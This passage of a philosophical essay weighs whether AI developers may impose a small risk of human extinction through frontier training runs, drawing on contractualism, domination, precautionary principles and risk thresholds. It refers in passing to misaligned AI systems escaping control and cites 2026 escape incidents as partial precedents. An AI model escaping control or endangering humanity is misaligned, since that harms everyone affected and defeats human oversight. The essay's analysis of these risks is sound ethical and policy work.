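The ex post contractualist can distinguish the two runs, but surprisingly, she objects strongly to the first run's 8,000 scattered deaths and hardly at all to the second run's small chance of extinction. Following a method that Steuwer describes, she ranks people by how badly they fare and considers the complaint of the worst-off person, whoever that turns out to be, then the second worst-off, and so on. In the first run, the worst-off person is practically certain to die, and so is the 7,000th worst-off, so thousands of people have complaints against death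 at almost full strength. In the second run, even the worst-off person has only a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which she shares with everyone else, so the contractualist must discount all 8 billion complaints to a millionth of their strength.

Steuwer found this problem with smaller numbers, in a case where the government can stop a deadly comet only by causing one man to lose a leg or by putting 40 million Californians at risk. If each Californian faces an independent one-in-40-million chance of death, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will die. If the risk instead comes from a gas that would kill either all of them or none, the chance of any death is one in 40 million. Both versions have an expected death toll of one. Steuwer argues that ex post contractualists should want both to discount complaints by their improbability and to treat equal expected losses alike. They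 can't do both in the gas case unless they add up millions of tiny complaints, which contractualists were trying to avoid.

The ex post view also makes the answer depend on who makes the decision. In a town of 10,000 people, the faulty adviser would have only about a 1 percent chance of killing anyone, so the town council might justify using it, and so might every other town's. A world government couldn't justify the same policy to the same people, because it would expect 8,000 deaths. Steuwer, who makes this point with Californian counties, reasonably calls the result absurd.

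### Which view should decide?

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) makes the best case against judging by prospects alone. In its example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. One medicine would leave both boys with a considerable visual impairment, valued at 0.8 on a scale where perfect sight is 1. A second medicine would save one boy's sight completely and leave the other with a severe impairment, valued at 0.65, and each boy has an even chance of either outcome. The second medicine gives each boy better prospects, with an expected value of 0.825.

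Teresa nevertheless knows that one boy will end up badly off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that she rightly gives extra weight to whoever is worse off, so if she could find out which boy it would be, she would choose the first medicine, whether it was Adam or Bill. They argue that since she would choose it with full information, she should choose it now.

This reasoning works well against the faulty adviser. Suppose the developer had a list of the 8,000 people the model would kill. If going ahead would be wrong whatever names were on the list, it is also wrong without the list. But the argument doesn't show that going ahead with the list would be wrong, just as foreseeable road deaths don't show that governments should close the roads. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also point out that nobody in their examples imposes a harm, since the boys would go blind without Teresa's help.

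The argument gives no reason against the extinction run. The developer would cancel the run if she knew it would kill everyone and start it if she knew it was safe, so she can't know in advance which choice she would make with full information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve themselves say that their argument implies nothing when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated.

Steuwer takes an argument for the ex ante view from Johann Frick. If a vaccine is a good bet for one person, despite a tiny risk of a fatal reaction, it seems right to give it to her. The same reasoning applies to each person in her position, so it seems right to vaccinate the whole population, even though somebody will eventually die. Vaccination involves a hidden conflict, because the person who dies loses for the sake of a policy that helps the rest, but extinction does not, because either everybody lives or everybody dies.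 If everyone stood to gain equally and cared only about her own survival, the developer could decide for all of them as she would for one.

But people care about more than their own survival. A mother who accepts a small risk to her life usually counts on her children outliving her. They probably will if the faulty adviser kills her, but if the superintelligence kills her, they die too. Her one-in-a-million risk is therefore worse in the second run, even from her own point of view. An ex ante contractualist can rank the extinction run as worse by counting what each person stands to lose when everyone else dies too. This seems to be the most sensible form of the view, although it is hard to say how much weight that further loss should have.

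Steuwer prefers a version based on objective chances rather than ignorance. He retells a story about a wartime air base whose pilots had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under a proposed plan, half the pilots, chosen by lot, would have flown with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and the rest would have stayed behind. This would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival before the draw, but the base refused. Steuwer thinks the refusal was right, because the plan would have doomed half the pilots from the moment they took off, while the ordinary missions gave each of them a real chance. The man who passed on the story couldn't vouch for its truth, but it works as a thought experiment.

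It is unclear whether the people at risk from a training run have a real chance in this sense. The design, data and scoring may already settle whether the system will be misaligned, even though nobody knows the answer. In that case, "one in a million" only describes the developer's uncertainty, and if the run is a bad one, everyone was doomed when it began. Steuwer's approach gives extra protection to a doomed person when we know that she exists but can't identify her, such as a Californian whose genes make the hazard fatal. Before a training run, nobody knows whether there is any such person, so the developer still has to rely on a guess.

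Curran's main example is close to the extinction run. A philanthropist can fund either treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal AI catastrophe, and the research would halve it. The research would save 50 lives on average, but Curran argues that philosophers sceptical of adding up complaints must choose the patients. On the ex ante view, each citizen's risk falls by only one in two million, so each has only a tiny complaint. On the ex post view, she thinks it matters whether the citizens' risks are independent. If they were, the philanthropist could tell the patients that he really expected to save about 50 other people. But the risk is shared, so he will almost certainly save nobody, and each complaint is again tiny.

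On her test, a small complaint matters only if the person who has it could permissibly refuse to bear the burden. For example, if Harry sees a child choking across a fairly dangerous road, he would be morally required to cross, even at a tiny risk to his life. His complaint against that risk therefore doesn't count against the child's need for help.

The same test gives implausible results for a training run. Suppose a run was certain to save one dying patient and had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. No individual could object to so small a risk when it would save a life, so all 8 billion complaints would drop out and the run would be permissible, although it would cause 8,000 expected deaths to prevent one. Curran writes about duties to help, and someone could reply that people have stronger complaints against those who endanger them than against those who fail to rescue them.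 That reply doesn't fully solve the problem, because we let ambulances endanger strangers to save one patient. We accept this partly because an ambulance passes perhaps a few thousand people, and the total risk to them is much smaller than the benefit to the patient. If each trip carried 8,000 expected deaths, we would ban ambulances however small the risk to each person, so the number of people at risk must matter.

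One way to make a catastrophic risk count is to decide which complaints matter before discounting them for improbability. Complaints against death would then always matter, and we could add up all 8 billion. Curran objects that this would forbid an airline to fly over an island with a single inhabitant, who might be killed by a falling plane, merely to shorten many passengers' journeys. This is a good objection to the procedure as a general rule, but it is weaker when the benefits also include saved lives, as they might in a training run. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) also argues, against the most popular ex ante and ex post views, that preventing a small risk of serious harm to very many people should sometimes take priority. Curran, however, suspects that no moral theory can consistently save the man on the track and also take catastrophic risks seriously.

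The one-in-a-million figure is favorable to the developer on either view, because nobody has shown that the risk is close to that small. Harry would plainly have to cross the road at a risk of one in a million, but it is much less clear that he would be wrong to call for help and stay where he was if the risk were one in 950. At that higher risk, complaints that seem negligible in the worked example would be serious on both the ex ante and ex post views.

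### Power over other people's survival

In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of Google's self-driving cars. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Maheshwari and Nyholm think that none of the usual theories fully explains why imposing this risk was wrong. They argue that it was a form of domination, a concept from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that being free means not living at another person's mercy.

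Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Maheshwari and Nyholm call power dominating when its holder can use it at will and with impunity, and the people subject to it have no control over how it is used. Their model case is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. The slave isn't free, because the master could change his mind at any time and nobody would stop him. The car companies had moved their tests to Arizona for its lax rules, and they didn't have to consult the residents. On this account, the companies could wrong the residents even if no car ever hit anyone.

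A developer that can start a dangerous run whenever it chooses has the same kind of power over far more people, and they can't move to another town. OpenAI's pauses don't change this, because people outside a company still rely on its goodwill if it decides when to pause and when to resume. They are better off if a regulator can forbid the run, a court can punish the company, or their representatives have a say before it starts. Maheshwari and Nyholm treat domination as a matter of degree, so each of these checks would make the power less objectionable.

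This account also distinguishes between the two imaginary runs, because only the faulty advice would leave survivors who could hold the developer accountable. That reason doesn't depend on the number of deaths. The prospect of dying in an extinction may deter developers, but it isn't a check that other people control.

The account is weaker on how much the benefits matter. Maheshwari and Nyholm first write that domination is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever the benefits. But in answering the objection that this would forbid playing frisbee, they say that domination is only one consideration and that benefits can outweigh it. They think the benefits of self-driving cars don't outweigh it for the residents of Chandler, but they give no general method for weighing the two. A developer who hopes to cure cancer would need to know whether that benefit could outweigh the domination.

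Pettit's account of domination also concerns relations between adults, so we need another moral principle to explain the wrong done to the world's children. A run can also be extremely dangerous even if it leaves nobody dominated. If a legitimate world body with every proper check approved a run with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, nobody would be at a company's mercy, but the decision would still be terrible. Checks on power are best understood as a requirement for a permissible run in addition to a low enough risk.

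### Would shared benefits make it fair?

Sven Ove Hansson doubted that informed consent could work for large projects and proposed a different justification for imposing risk. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, he holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This explains the original cases well. Drivers endanger one another, but each benefits from being able to drive. A pedestrian who never drives still benefits from ambulances and deliveries. The roulette player's friend is not part of any such system and gets no benefit from the risk.

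A training run could qualify under this rule if the people it put at risk shared in benefits such as cheaper medicine and longer lives. Take a farmer who will never use a chatbot. Suppose the run leads to a malaria drug that reaches her village and lowers her chance of dying by one in a thousand. If the run carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, it would reduce her risk of death a thousand times more than it increased it, which would clearly be to her advantage if she considered only her own life. If the risk of extinction were one in 950, she would be slightly worse off even with the drug. Sharing the benefits can therefore justify a risk to the person who bears it, but whether it does depends on the size of the risk and the size of the benefit, and nobody knows either.

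Imposing a risk on someone may be unfair even when it is a good bet for them. If your neighbour stakes your house on a horse without asking you and promises you half the winnings, he has no right to place that bet, even at excellent odds. Driving seems fairer partly because everyone on the road imposes similar risks on everyone else, whereas the farmer imposes no comparable risk on the developer. That difference can't be decisive by itself, because people living near a hospital accept the noise and danger of its helicopters without endangering the pilots. But they can rely on the hospital to treat them when they are ill, and they have usually had some influence over where it was built. The farmer has only the company's hope that its model will help discover a drug and that somebody will sell it to her at a price she can afford.

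The order of events makes her position worse, because she bears the risk when the run starts and any benefits arrive later, if at all. A developer could reduce this problem by signing enforceable agreements before the run, for example to license any resulting medicines at cost in poor countries. She could not enforce a general promise that AI will benefit humanity.

If the gains go mainly to the developers and their investors, the run fails Hansson's test for most people on Earth. It also looks worse to a contractualist, because the farmer can object to a risk to her life, while the developer's strongest objection to cancelling the run is that he would be less rich. *Imposing Risks* identifies a further wrong, exploitation, in which one person takes unfair advantage of another's vulnerability. A company exploits people in this sense if it imposes the risk on them because they are in no position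 to demand a share of the gains.

Compensation after an accident wouldn't fix such an exchange. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism, which asks whether a practice was justifiable to each person in advance, can't explain why people harmed by a useful but risky practice should receive reasonable compensation. If the practice was justifiable to them beforehand, it is hard to see what new complaint the accident gives them. This is a weakness for ordinary accidents, where most people think the victim should be paid. It makes no practical difference for extinction, because all the justification and sharing would have to come before the harm.

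A developer who claims to offer a fair exchange should also be able to say which part of the risk is needed for which benefit. If a smaller, specialised model could find the malaria drug, the farmer would get the same benefit without the danger of a superintelligence. The developer would then have to show that the farmer also gains from whatever else the extra risk makes possible.

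## Are some outcomes so bad that no expected benefit justifies risking them?

Even if a developer could show that the farmer would gain from the extra risk, some philosophers would forbid the run because they think certain outcomes are so bad that nobody should risk them for any benefit. An exclusion rule applies this view by forbidding an act because of what it might cause, without weighing its possible benefits.

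Suppose a training run has a 95 percent chance of success, worth 10 on some scale of value, and a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe, worth −100. Never running it is worth 0. The run's expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so someone who goes by expected value alone would choose it over never running it. An exclusion rule forbids the run, and would still forbid it if success were worth 10,000. Many people would put extinction far below −100, but defenders of the rule don't need to agree on a number.

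Nicholas Rescher defended this attitude in his book *Risk* (1983). He argued that some hazards are unacceptable even when the odds strongly favour a good result, because the possible loss is so much greater than the possible gain. He thought a rational person wouldn't accept any chance of losing his mind or his freedom, however small, to avoid losing a hair. Yet people do take risks like this, such as when they drive across town for a haircut despite a tiny chance of dying in a crash.

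Martin Peterson stated the idea more formally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that his rule excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level. The rule doesn't determine which of the remaining options to take. A developer who had to give up a frontier run could still build a smaller model or spend the money on safety research.

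### Choosing by the worst case

Much of the debate about such rules comes from environmental policy, where people call them precautionary principles. Some are mild. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, this would only stop governments from using scientific disagreement as an excuse for delay. The 1998 Wingspread statement, by around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, goes further. It calls for precautions against threats to human health even where cause and effect are not fully established, and for examining every alternative, including no action.

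Neither text settles whether a developer should start a particular run, so some philosophers have borrowed a rule from decision theory called maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case and needs no probabilities. The worst result of the imaginary run is −100 and the worst result of cancelling it is 0, so maximin requires cancelling. A related rule, minimax regret, minimizes the most one could lose by choosing wrongly. Cancelling a safe run forfeits 10 and starting a dangerous one loses 100, so this rule also requires cancelling. But it would require starting the run if success were worth 200, so it is not an exclusion rule.

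Maximin is absurd as a general policy. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, even if the second has a 99 percent chance of yielding 15. Stephen Gardiner therefore restricted the rule in 2006, using conditions that the philosopher John Rawls had suggested. In Gardiner's "core" precautionary principle, maximin applies only when:

- the probabilities are unknown or extremely insecure;
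- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

His everyday example is insurance. A homeowner gives up a premium she will hardly miss to avoid a loss she couldn't bear.

Frontier training fits the condition about probabilities well. Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to forecast a loss of control, and the insiders' probability estimates are personal judgements. Training also fits the condition about unacceptable outcomes, since hardly anyone would call extinction acceptable.

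Whether the threat is realistic depends on the training run. An essay from Brookings, an American think tank, argues that AI firms "are not very close" to a system that could threaten humanity, though it admits that this contradicts the industry's consensus. It also says that companies must eventually deal with the risk if they want to build superintelligence. A sceptic can therefore accept that the condition would hold for a run likely to produce superintelligence, but deny that anyone is about to start one.

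David Resnik proposed judging whether a threat is plausible by criteria such as coherence, precedent and precision. The idea of a misaligned AI system escaping control is coherent, and the incidents of July and September 2026 are partial precedents. But the threat is imprecise, because nobody can describe in any detail how an escape would lead to everyone's death.

The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. That minimum is what they would have without the training run, which is roughly today's world plus whatever safer systems developers could still build. A healthy person in a rich country might care little about improving on that, but someone with a fatal disease might care about it more than anything else. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of society without knowing what place they would have in it. Someone who didn't know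 whether she would be the healthy person or the patient could hardly be indifferent to a cure.

A defender of Gardiner could reply that we should count only the gains that require the dangerous run. If specialised models could find most of the cures, people might care relatively little about the rest. This is a sensible way to apply the condition, but specialised models may not be able to find most of the cures.

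Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to hold when the worst outcome is so bad that no potential gain could outweigh it, however much people want the gain. The patient might long for a cure and still think it wasn't worth risking everyone's death. On this reading, AI training meets the condition if extinction is that bad. But claiming that extinction is that bad assumes what the exclusion rule was supposed to establish. Someone who thinks a great enough benefit could outweigh a small chance of extinction will deny that the condition holds.

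Gardiner's principle therefore gives a strong reason to cancel a run whose main benefit is a somewhat better product, but it helps much less with a run that might end a major disease. *There is no core to precaution* doubts that any single formula could do better. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation together match our intuitions more closely than Gardiner's principle does, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. Careful people may well behave this way, but a developer who has followed every good practice and still faces a serious risk needs to know whether to go ahead.

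### Principles for catastrophes

*Irreversible and Catastrophic*, by the legal scholar Sunstein (2006), proposes two narrower principles. The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle says that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. Both allow regulators to weigh the benefits of precaution against its costs, so they can reject an option that is too expensive.

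Lauren Hartzell-Nichols also wrote a principle that applies only to catastrophes. Its eight conditions define a catastrophe, state how much we must know about the threat before acting, and describe suitable precautions. She added a procedure in which decision-makers assess the likelihood of harm under different scenarios, list the available precautions, and name the people responsible for taking them. Naming those people would have been useful at OpenAI, which missed early warnings before the July attack.

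Simon Caney's argument about climate change gives a moral reason for such principles. He holds that human rights are too fundamental to discount, so if one option could plausibly lead to serious rights violations and another could not, we must choose the other, however unlikely the violations are. This would explain why the patient's hope doesn't justify the run. She has a right not to be killed, but probably no right to a medicine that nobody has invented yet. But Caney treats a plausible violation as if it were certain. That would forbid driving, since every driver might plausibly kill a pedestrian. Caney can answer that his argument concerns rich people who impose catastrophic risks on poor people and keep nearly all the benefits. This answer works for climate change, but it would be less convincing for a run whose benefits were widely shared.

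In another argument about climate change, Catriona McKinnon says we should not leave future generations in conditions we could never have agreed to, in which justice would be impossible. This argument applies well to a future in which people survive under the permanent control of a misaligned AI system. It does not apply to extinction, which would leave no future generation to suffer the injustice, so the objection to extinction has to rest on something else.

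### Caution without an exclusion rule

A person can give extra weight to the worst case and still accept some risk of it for the sake of other benefits. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving this extra weight. One is ambiguity aversion, which means deciding as though the probabilities were unfavourable when we can't assign precise ones. The other is risk avoidance, which means giving more weight to bad outcomes even when we know how likely they are.

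The imaginary run has a positive expected value only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Suppose the developer knows only that the chance is between 1 and 20 percent. The expected value is 8.9 at 1 percent and −12 at 20 percent. An ambiguity-averse person decides as if the chance were 20 percent and cancels the run. If research later showed that the chance was exactly 5 percent, she would no longer have this reason for caution.

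A risk-avoidant person might still refuse at exactly 5 percent. In Lara Buchak's theory in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), we start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvement, but we may give the improvement less weight than its probability. One simple version squares the probability, which makes the run worth −100 + 0.95² × 110, or about −0.7, instead of 4.5. This moderate caution is enough to reject the run, but a large enough benefit would make the run acceptable, so a person who reasons this way isn't committed to any exclusion rule.

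Greg Bognar thinks we need no special principles here. If we don't know the probabilities, he says, we can treat all outcomes as equally likely and maximise expected value. With two outcomes, the run is then worth −45, and he would cancel it just as Gardiner would. But the result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we list nine ways for the run to go well and one for it to go badly, it is worth −1. With 19 ways to go well, it is worth 4.5 again. Sven Ove Hansson warns that invented probabilities of this kind create an "illusion of control".

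### The value of waiting

Even someone who cares only about expected value may have a good reason not to start the run today. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that making an irreversible choice now gives up the value of being able to decide later with more information. Economists call this quasi-option value. If a company waits a year before deciding whether to clear a rainforest, biologists can find out what lives there before the company does something it can't undo. Comparing clearing the forest now with never clearing it leaves out this value.

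Suppose the developer can wait for one period and learn for certain whether the run is safe or dangerous. The delay reduces the value of success from 10 to 8, and nobody else starts the same run in the meantime.

| | If the run is safe (95%) | If the run is dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run now | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Never run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn which, then decide | 8 | 0 | 7.6 |
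| Wait, learn nothing, then run | 8 | −100 | 2.6 |

Waiting to find out is worth 3.1 more than running now. So a positive expected value isn't enough to decide whether to start, because the developer has to compare running now with running later with more information, as well as with not running.

The case for waiting depends on the damage being irreversible. If the developer could repair the damage from a bad run, with a total loss of 2, running now would be worth 9.5 − 0.1 = 9.4, which is more than waiting. She should then run the training now and see what happens. Most software companies work this way, and it is the right approach for most software.

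Running now is better than waiting if delay reduces the gain too much. Running now has an expected value of 4.5, and a 95 percent chance of the delayed gain is worth less than that if the gain falls below about 4.7. Running now can also be better when the benefit is very large. If delay always destroys a fifth of the gain, waiting avoids an expected loss of 5 but gives up 0.19 times the value of success, so running now is better once success is worth more than about 26. Beyond that point, the argument from waiting no longer rules out the run, though an exclusion rule still would.

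Waiting is also the worse choice if it teaches the developer nothing, as the table shows, because she then takes the same gamble later for a smaller prize. But even an imperfect test can make waiting better. If the test never raises a false alarm and catches a fraction *d* of dangerous runs, waiting is worth 2.6 + 5*d*, which exceeds 4.5 once the test catches more than 38 percent of them. It is far from clear that any existing test of a frontier model would do that for the danger that matters most, and some facts about a superintelligence may be impossible to learn without building one.

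The case for waiting therefore depends on what we plan to do in the meantime. Alan Randall thinks that the more evidence a precaution is likely to produce, the less evidence of danger we should require before taking it. So a pause in which researchers test ways of detecting misalignment requires less evidence of danger than one in which they only wait.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. Chisholm and Clarke, two economists who defend precaution, point out that greenhouse gases released while governments delay stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. Similarly, a pause in AI development could mean the deaths of patients whom faster progress might have saved. The drop from 10 to 8 is meant to include such losses, and anyone who thinks they are much greater would need a lower number than 8.

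### What if stopping is dangerous too?

In the cases discussed so far, the cautious option has been safe. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, considers cases where it is not. His opening example is playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who was broke and would soon die without treatment she couldn't afford might reasonably accept. Humanity faces what Baum calls a great downside dilemma when it must choose between a technology that could end civilisation and the hardships of life without it. One of his examples is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is intelligent across a wide range of subjects.

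Baum imagines an AGI with a 51 percent chance of doubling the human population, without lowering anyone's quality of life, and a 49 percent chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the expected population after launch would be 8.16 billion, so someone whose only goal was for as many people as possible to live well should launch it. Baum leaves the question open, but most people would think the launch insane, and that reaction is a large part of why exclusion rules appeal to people.

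In a harder example, the AGI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60 percent chance of dying out from something else, such as nuclear war. An exclusion rule against risking extinction forbids both options. Maximin ranks them equally because their worst cases are the same. The obvious approach is to compare the chances of survival, which are 50 percent with the AGI and 40 percent without it.

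That comparison favours the AGI only if a successful one would remove the other threats. If it left them unchanged, the chance of survival would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. The choice also depends on timing, because a 60 percent risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.9 percent a year. Waiting five years would add a risk of roughly 4.5 percent, which would be worthwhile if research in that time cut the AGI's own risk by a little more than two percentage points.

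A similar point answers the argument that giving up advanced technology would doom humanity anyway. The Sun will swell into a red giant in 5 or 6 billion years, and our descendants will need remarkable machines to survive that. That is a reason not to ban such machines forever, but it doesn't justify hurrying to build them.

Baum thinks the right choice about AGI depends on the details. He suggests that not spraying particles to cool the planet may be best, however painful global warming becomes, if civilisation could survive the warming but not a sudden end to the spraying. He also points out that improving the human condition makes desperate gambles less attractive. A developer who appeals to desperation would therefore have to show that humanity is likely to perish without the training run. The usual promises of cures and wealth don't support this much stronger claim.

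Sunstein raised a broader form of this problem in 2005, against a strong precautionary principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argued that because regulation also creates possible risks, the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating, and so gives no guidance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this objection works only against a principle that any risk can trigger, and only when the dangers on both sides are about equal. Most versions of the principle require a severe danger.

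Daniel Steel's reply is more useful for AI, because extinction is severe enough to satisfy any version of the precautionary principle. He requires precautions to be proportional, by which he means that the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends, and that we should choose the least costly precaution that passes this test. To find a consistent version, we decide which harm to prevent and then look for the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle doesn't forbid its own precaution.

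If any conceivable route to extinction were enough to trigger Steel's principle, it would forbid both the training run and a pause, because a paused world might fail to stop a deadly pandemic. A higher standard of evidence could distinguish them. The case against a five-year pause requires evidence of a disaster that would kill everyone and of an AI that would have prevented it. For the case against the run, we need evidence that a system could escape control and go on to kill everyone. Developers have already seen small escapes, but nothing like the later steps toward extinction. If the case against the run is therefore stronger, the principle can forbid the run and permit the pause. If the evidence is equally weak for both, appealing to proportionality won't help the principle distinguish them.

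Steel also argues from history that authorities have often taken too long to respond to emerging threats, while supposed cases of excessive precaution usually involved no regulation or something minor, such as a warning label on US products containing saccharin. This is a fair answer to the charge that precaution stops all progress. It is weaker support for halting frontier AI, which would impose a far greater burden than a warning label.

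### Why ignore any risk at all?

As worded, Peterson's rule applies to any non-zero probability of disaster. Nobody can prove that building a botanist's leaf-sorting model has exactly zero chance of contributing to human extinction, or that not building it does, so the rule forbids both options. A usable rule needs a threshold probability below which we ignore the danger, and its defenders then have to justify where they set it.

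With a floor, it also matters whether we assess training runs separately or together. A floor of one in 900 would allow each of 100 runs with a one-in-950 chance of extinction, although together they would carry a risk of 10 percent. We could apply the floor to the whole series instead, but then somebody has to decide whether the series consists of one company's runs, one country's or everyone's. A company that had taken no risks so far might also be denied a run because of the risks its rivals had already taken.

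Requiring evidence as well as a probability solves part of the problem. Neil Manson objects that we can always imagine a precaution leading to catastrophe in the long run. Resnik's criteria of plausibility let us dismiss such stories when nothing supports them, without working out how improbable they are. We still need the probability floor, however, because some dangers are well understood but too unlikely to bother with.

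In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the philosopher Orri Stefánsson proved that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. A simple chain of choices illustrates the problem. Suppose we think that curing a disease is worth an extra one-in-a-million chance of extinction, but that no number of cures is worth an extra one-in-100 chance. Now imagine we are offered 10,000 cures one after another, each adding one in a million to the chance of extinction. If every trade makes things better, the whole series must too. But the series adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction, which we said no number of cures could justify.

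We must give up one of these beliefs. We could refuse even the first cure, but that seems cruel and would rule out much of ordinary life. We could accept all 10,000, but then we have no exclusion rule. Or we could accept cures until the total risk reaches some limit and refuse the next one, even though it offers the same benefit for the same added risk as the last.

An exclusion rule is easier to defend as a budget for the total risk of extinction than as a claim that extinction is infinitely bad. A family that has spent its holiday money turns down an outing it would have enjoyed, without claiming that this outing is worse than the earlier ones. Refusing the next cure looks arbitrary, but it can follow from the same kind of limit. A developer would then have to show how much of humanity's risk budget her training run would use, and why she should be the one to use it.

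## How small would the probability have to be, and who must show it?

Setting a limit on extinction risk requires a number, and Häggström looks for one by starting with risks that nobody minds. He would refuse to let a taxi driver jump over a canal at a 1 percent risk of a fatal crash, but he wouldn't object to a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10^30 risk, because crossing any street is far more dangerous. He suspects that even the chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing a street is greater than 1 in 10^30, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War.

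The highest acceptable risk from a new AI model is therefore above 1 in 10^30. Häggström next considers a risk of one in a million, which means 8,000 expected deaths, and calls these "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he doesn't conclude that the risk is forbidden, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can lead to absurd results. On some of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the future, which include people in other galaxies, even a 1 in 10^30 risk means an expected loss of trillions of lives, which would rule out even crossing a street. Häggström gives the 8,000 deaths great weight, but he won't say how large a benefit would outweigh them.

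Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer to someone who dismisses Hubinger's 10 percent as Pascal's mugging, but not to a developer who says her next training run carries a one-in-a-million risk. Häggström's caution still applies in that case.

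### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He imagined future models finding the true quantum theory of gravity and explaining why anything exists. He admitted that his own Faust parameter might be as high as 2 percent.

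Häggström gives a different reason for the 2 percent, that AI might save humanity from other threats. Aaronson hopes it will, but says he doesn't know whether it will. He ties the number to knowledge instead. He also warns against too much caution. In his view, the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were saving the world, but they made countries burn more fossil fuel and so helped cause the climate crisis. He was working at OpenAI when he wrote this.

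Aaronson has given another 2 percent figure that is easy to confuse with this one. In *On being wrong about AI*, he recalls estimating the chance of the classic disaster story, in which a superintelligence destroys humanity while pursuing some pointless goal. Half joking, he took the geometric mean of 50 percent, which his most worried friends would consider sane, and 0.1 percent, which his other friends would, and got about 2 percent. He thinks an existential catastrophe in which AI plays some part is much more likely.

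A 2 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson may sincerely think that risk is worth taking for the answers, but many people would rather keep their children alive than learn what came before the Big Bang. The Faust of legend pledged only his own soul, and a Faust parameter likewise describes only what one person would accept. It doesn't give that person the authority to accept the risk for anyone else.

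Häggström doesn't say what probability he would accept, only that it is far below the current risk, which he puts at tens of percent. He reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a range of 10 to 25 percent. If those estimates are anywhere near right, AI development fails even Aaronson's generous test.

### Thirty-five releases

A 2 percent limit on the risk from each model allows a much higher total risk than a 2 percent limit for AI as a whole. Häggström points out that if Altman could accept 2 percent for GPT-5, he could accept it again for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and his rivals could do the same. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98^*n*, which is about 82 percent after ten releases and 49 percent after 35.

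The risks may not be independent, and assuming that they are could make the estimate too high or too low. If the danger depends on a single fact about current training methods, which makes every model safe or every model fatal, then all 35 releases share one 2 percent risk, and anyone who survives the first will survive the rest. If instead at most one release can be fatal, say the first superintelligence, and each of the 35 has a 2 percent chance of being the one, then the risks add up to 70 percent.

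| How the dangers are related | Chance that one of 35 releases is fatal |
|---|---|
| All depend on the same fact | 2% |
| Independent | 51% |
| At most one release can be fatal | 70% |

A careful developer would reassess the danger before each of the 35 releases, using everything she had learned from the earlier ones. If she correctly put the risk at 2 percent every time, the chance of surviving all 35 would be 49 percent, whether or not the dangers were related. To keep the total risk at 2 percent, the risk from each release would have to stay below about one in 1,700.

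The way companies measure risk can hide this build-up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers look at "marginal risk", the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Each new model can then look only slightly worse than the last while the total risk keeps rising. Because companies use different baselines, nobody is adding up the total.

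### Limits in other industries

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have published numerical limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cite several of them.

| Activity | Harm | Limit | Cited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, US | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Koessler and colleagues |
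| Aircraft, US | Fatality rate | 1 in 100,000 per hour | Engels and colleagues |
| Nuclear reactors, US | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per year | Engels and colleagues |
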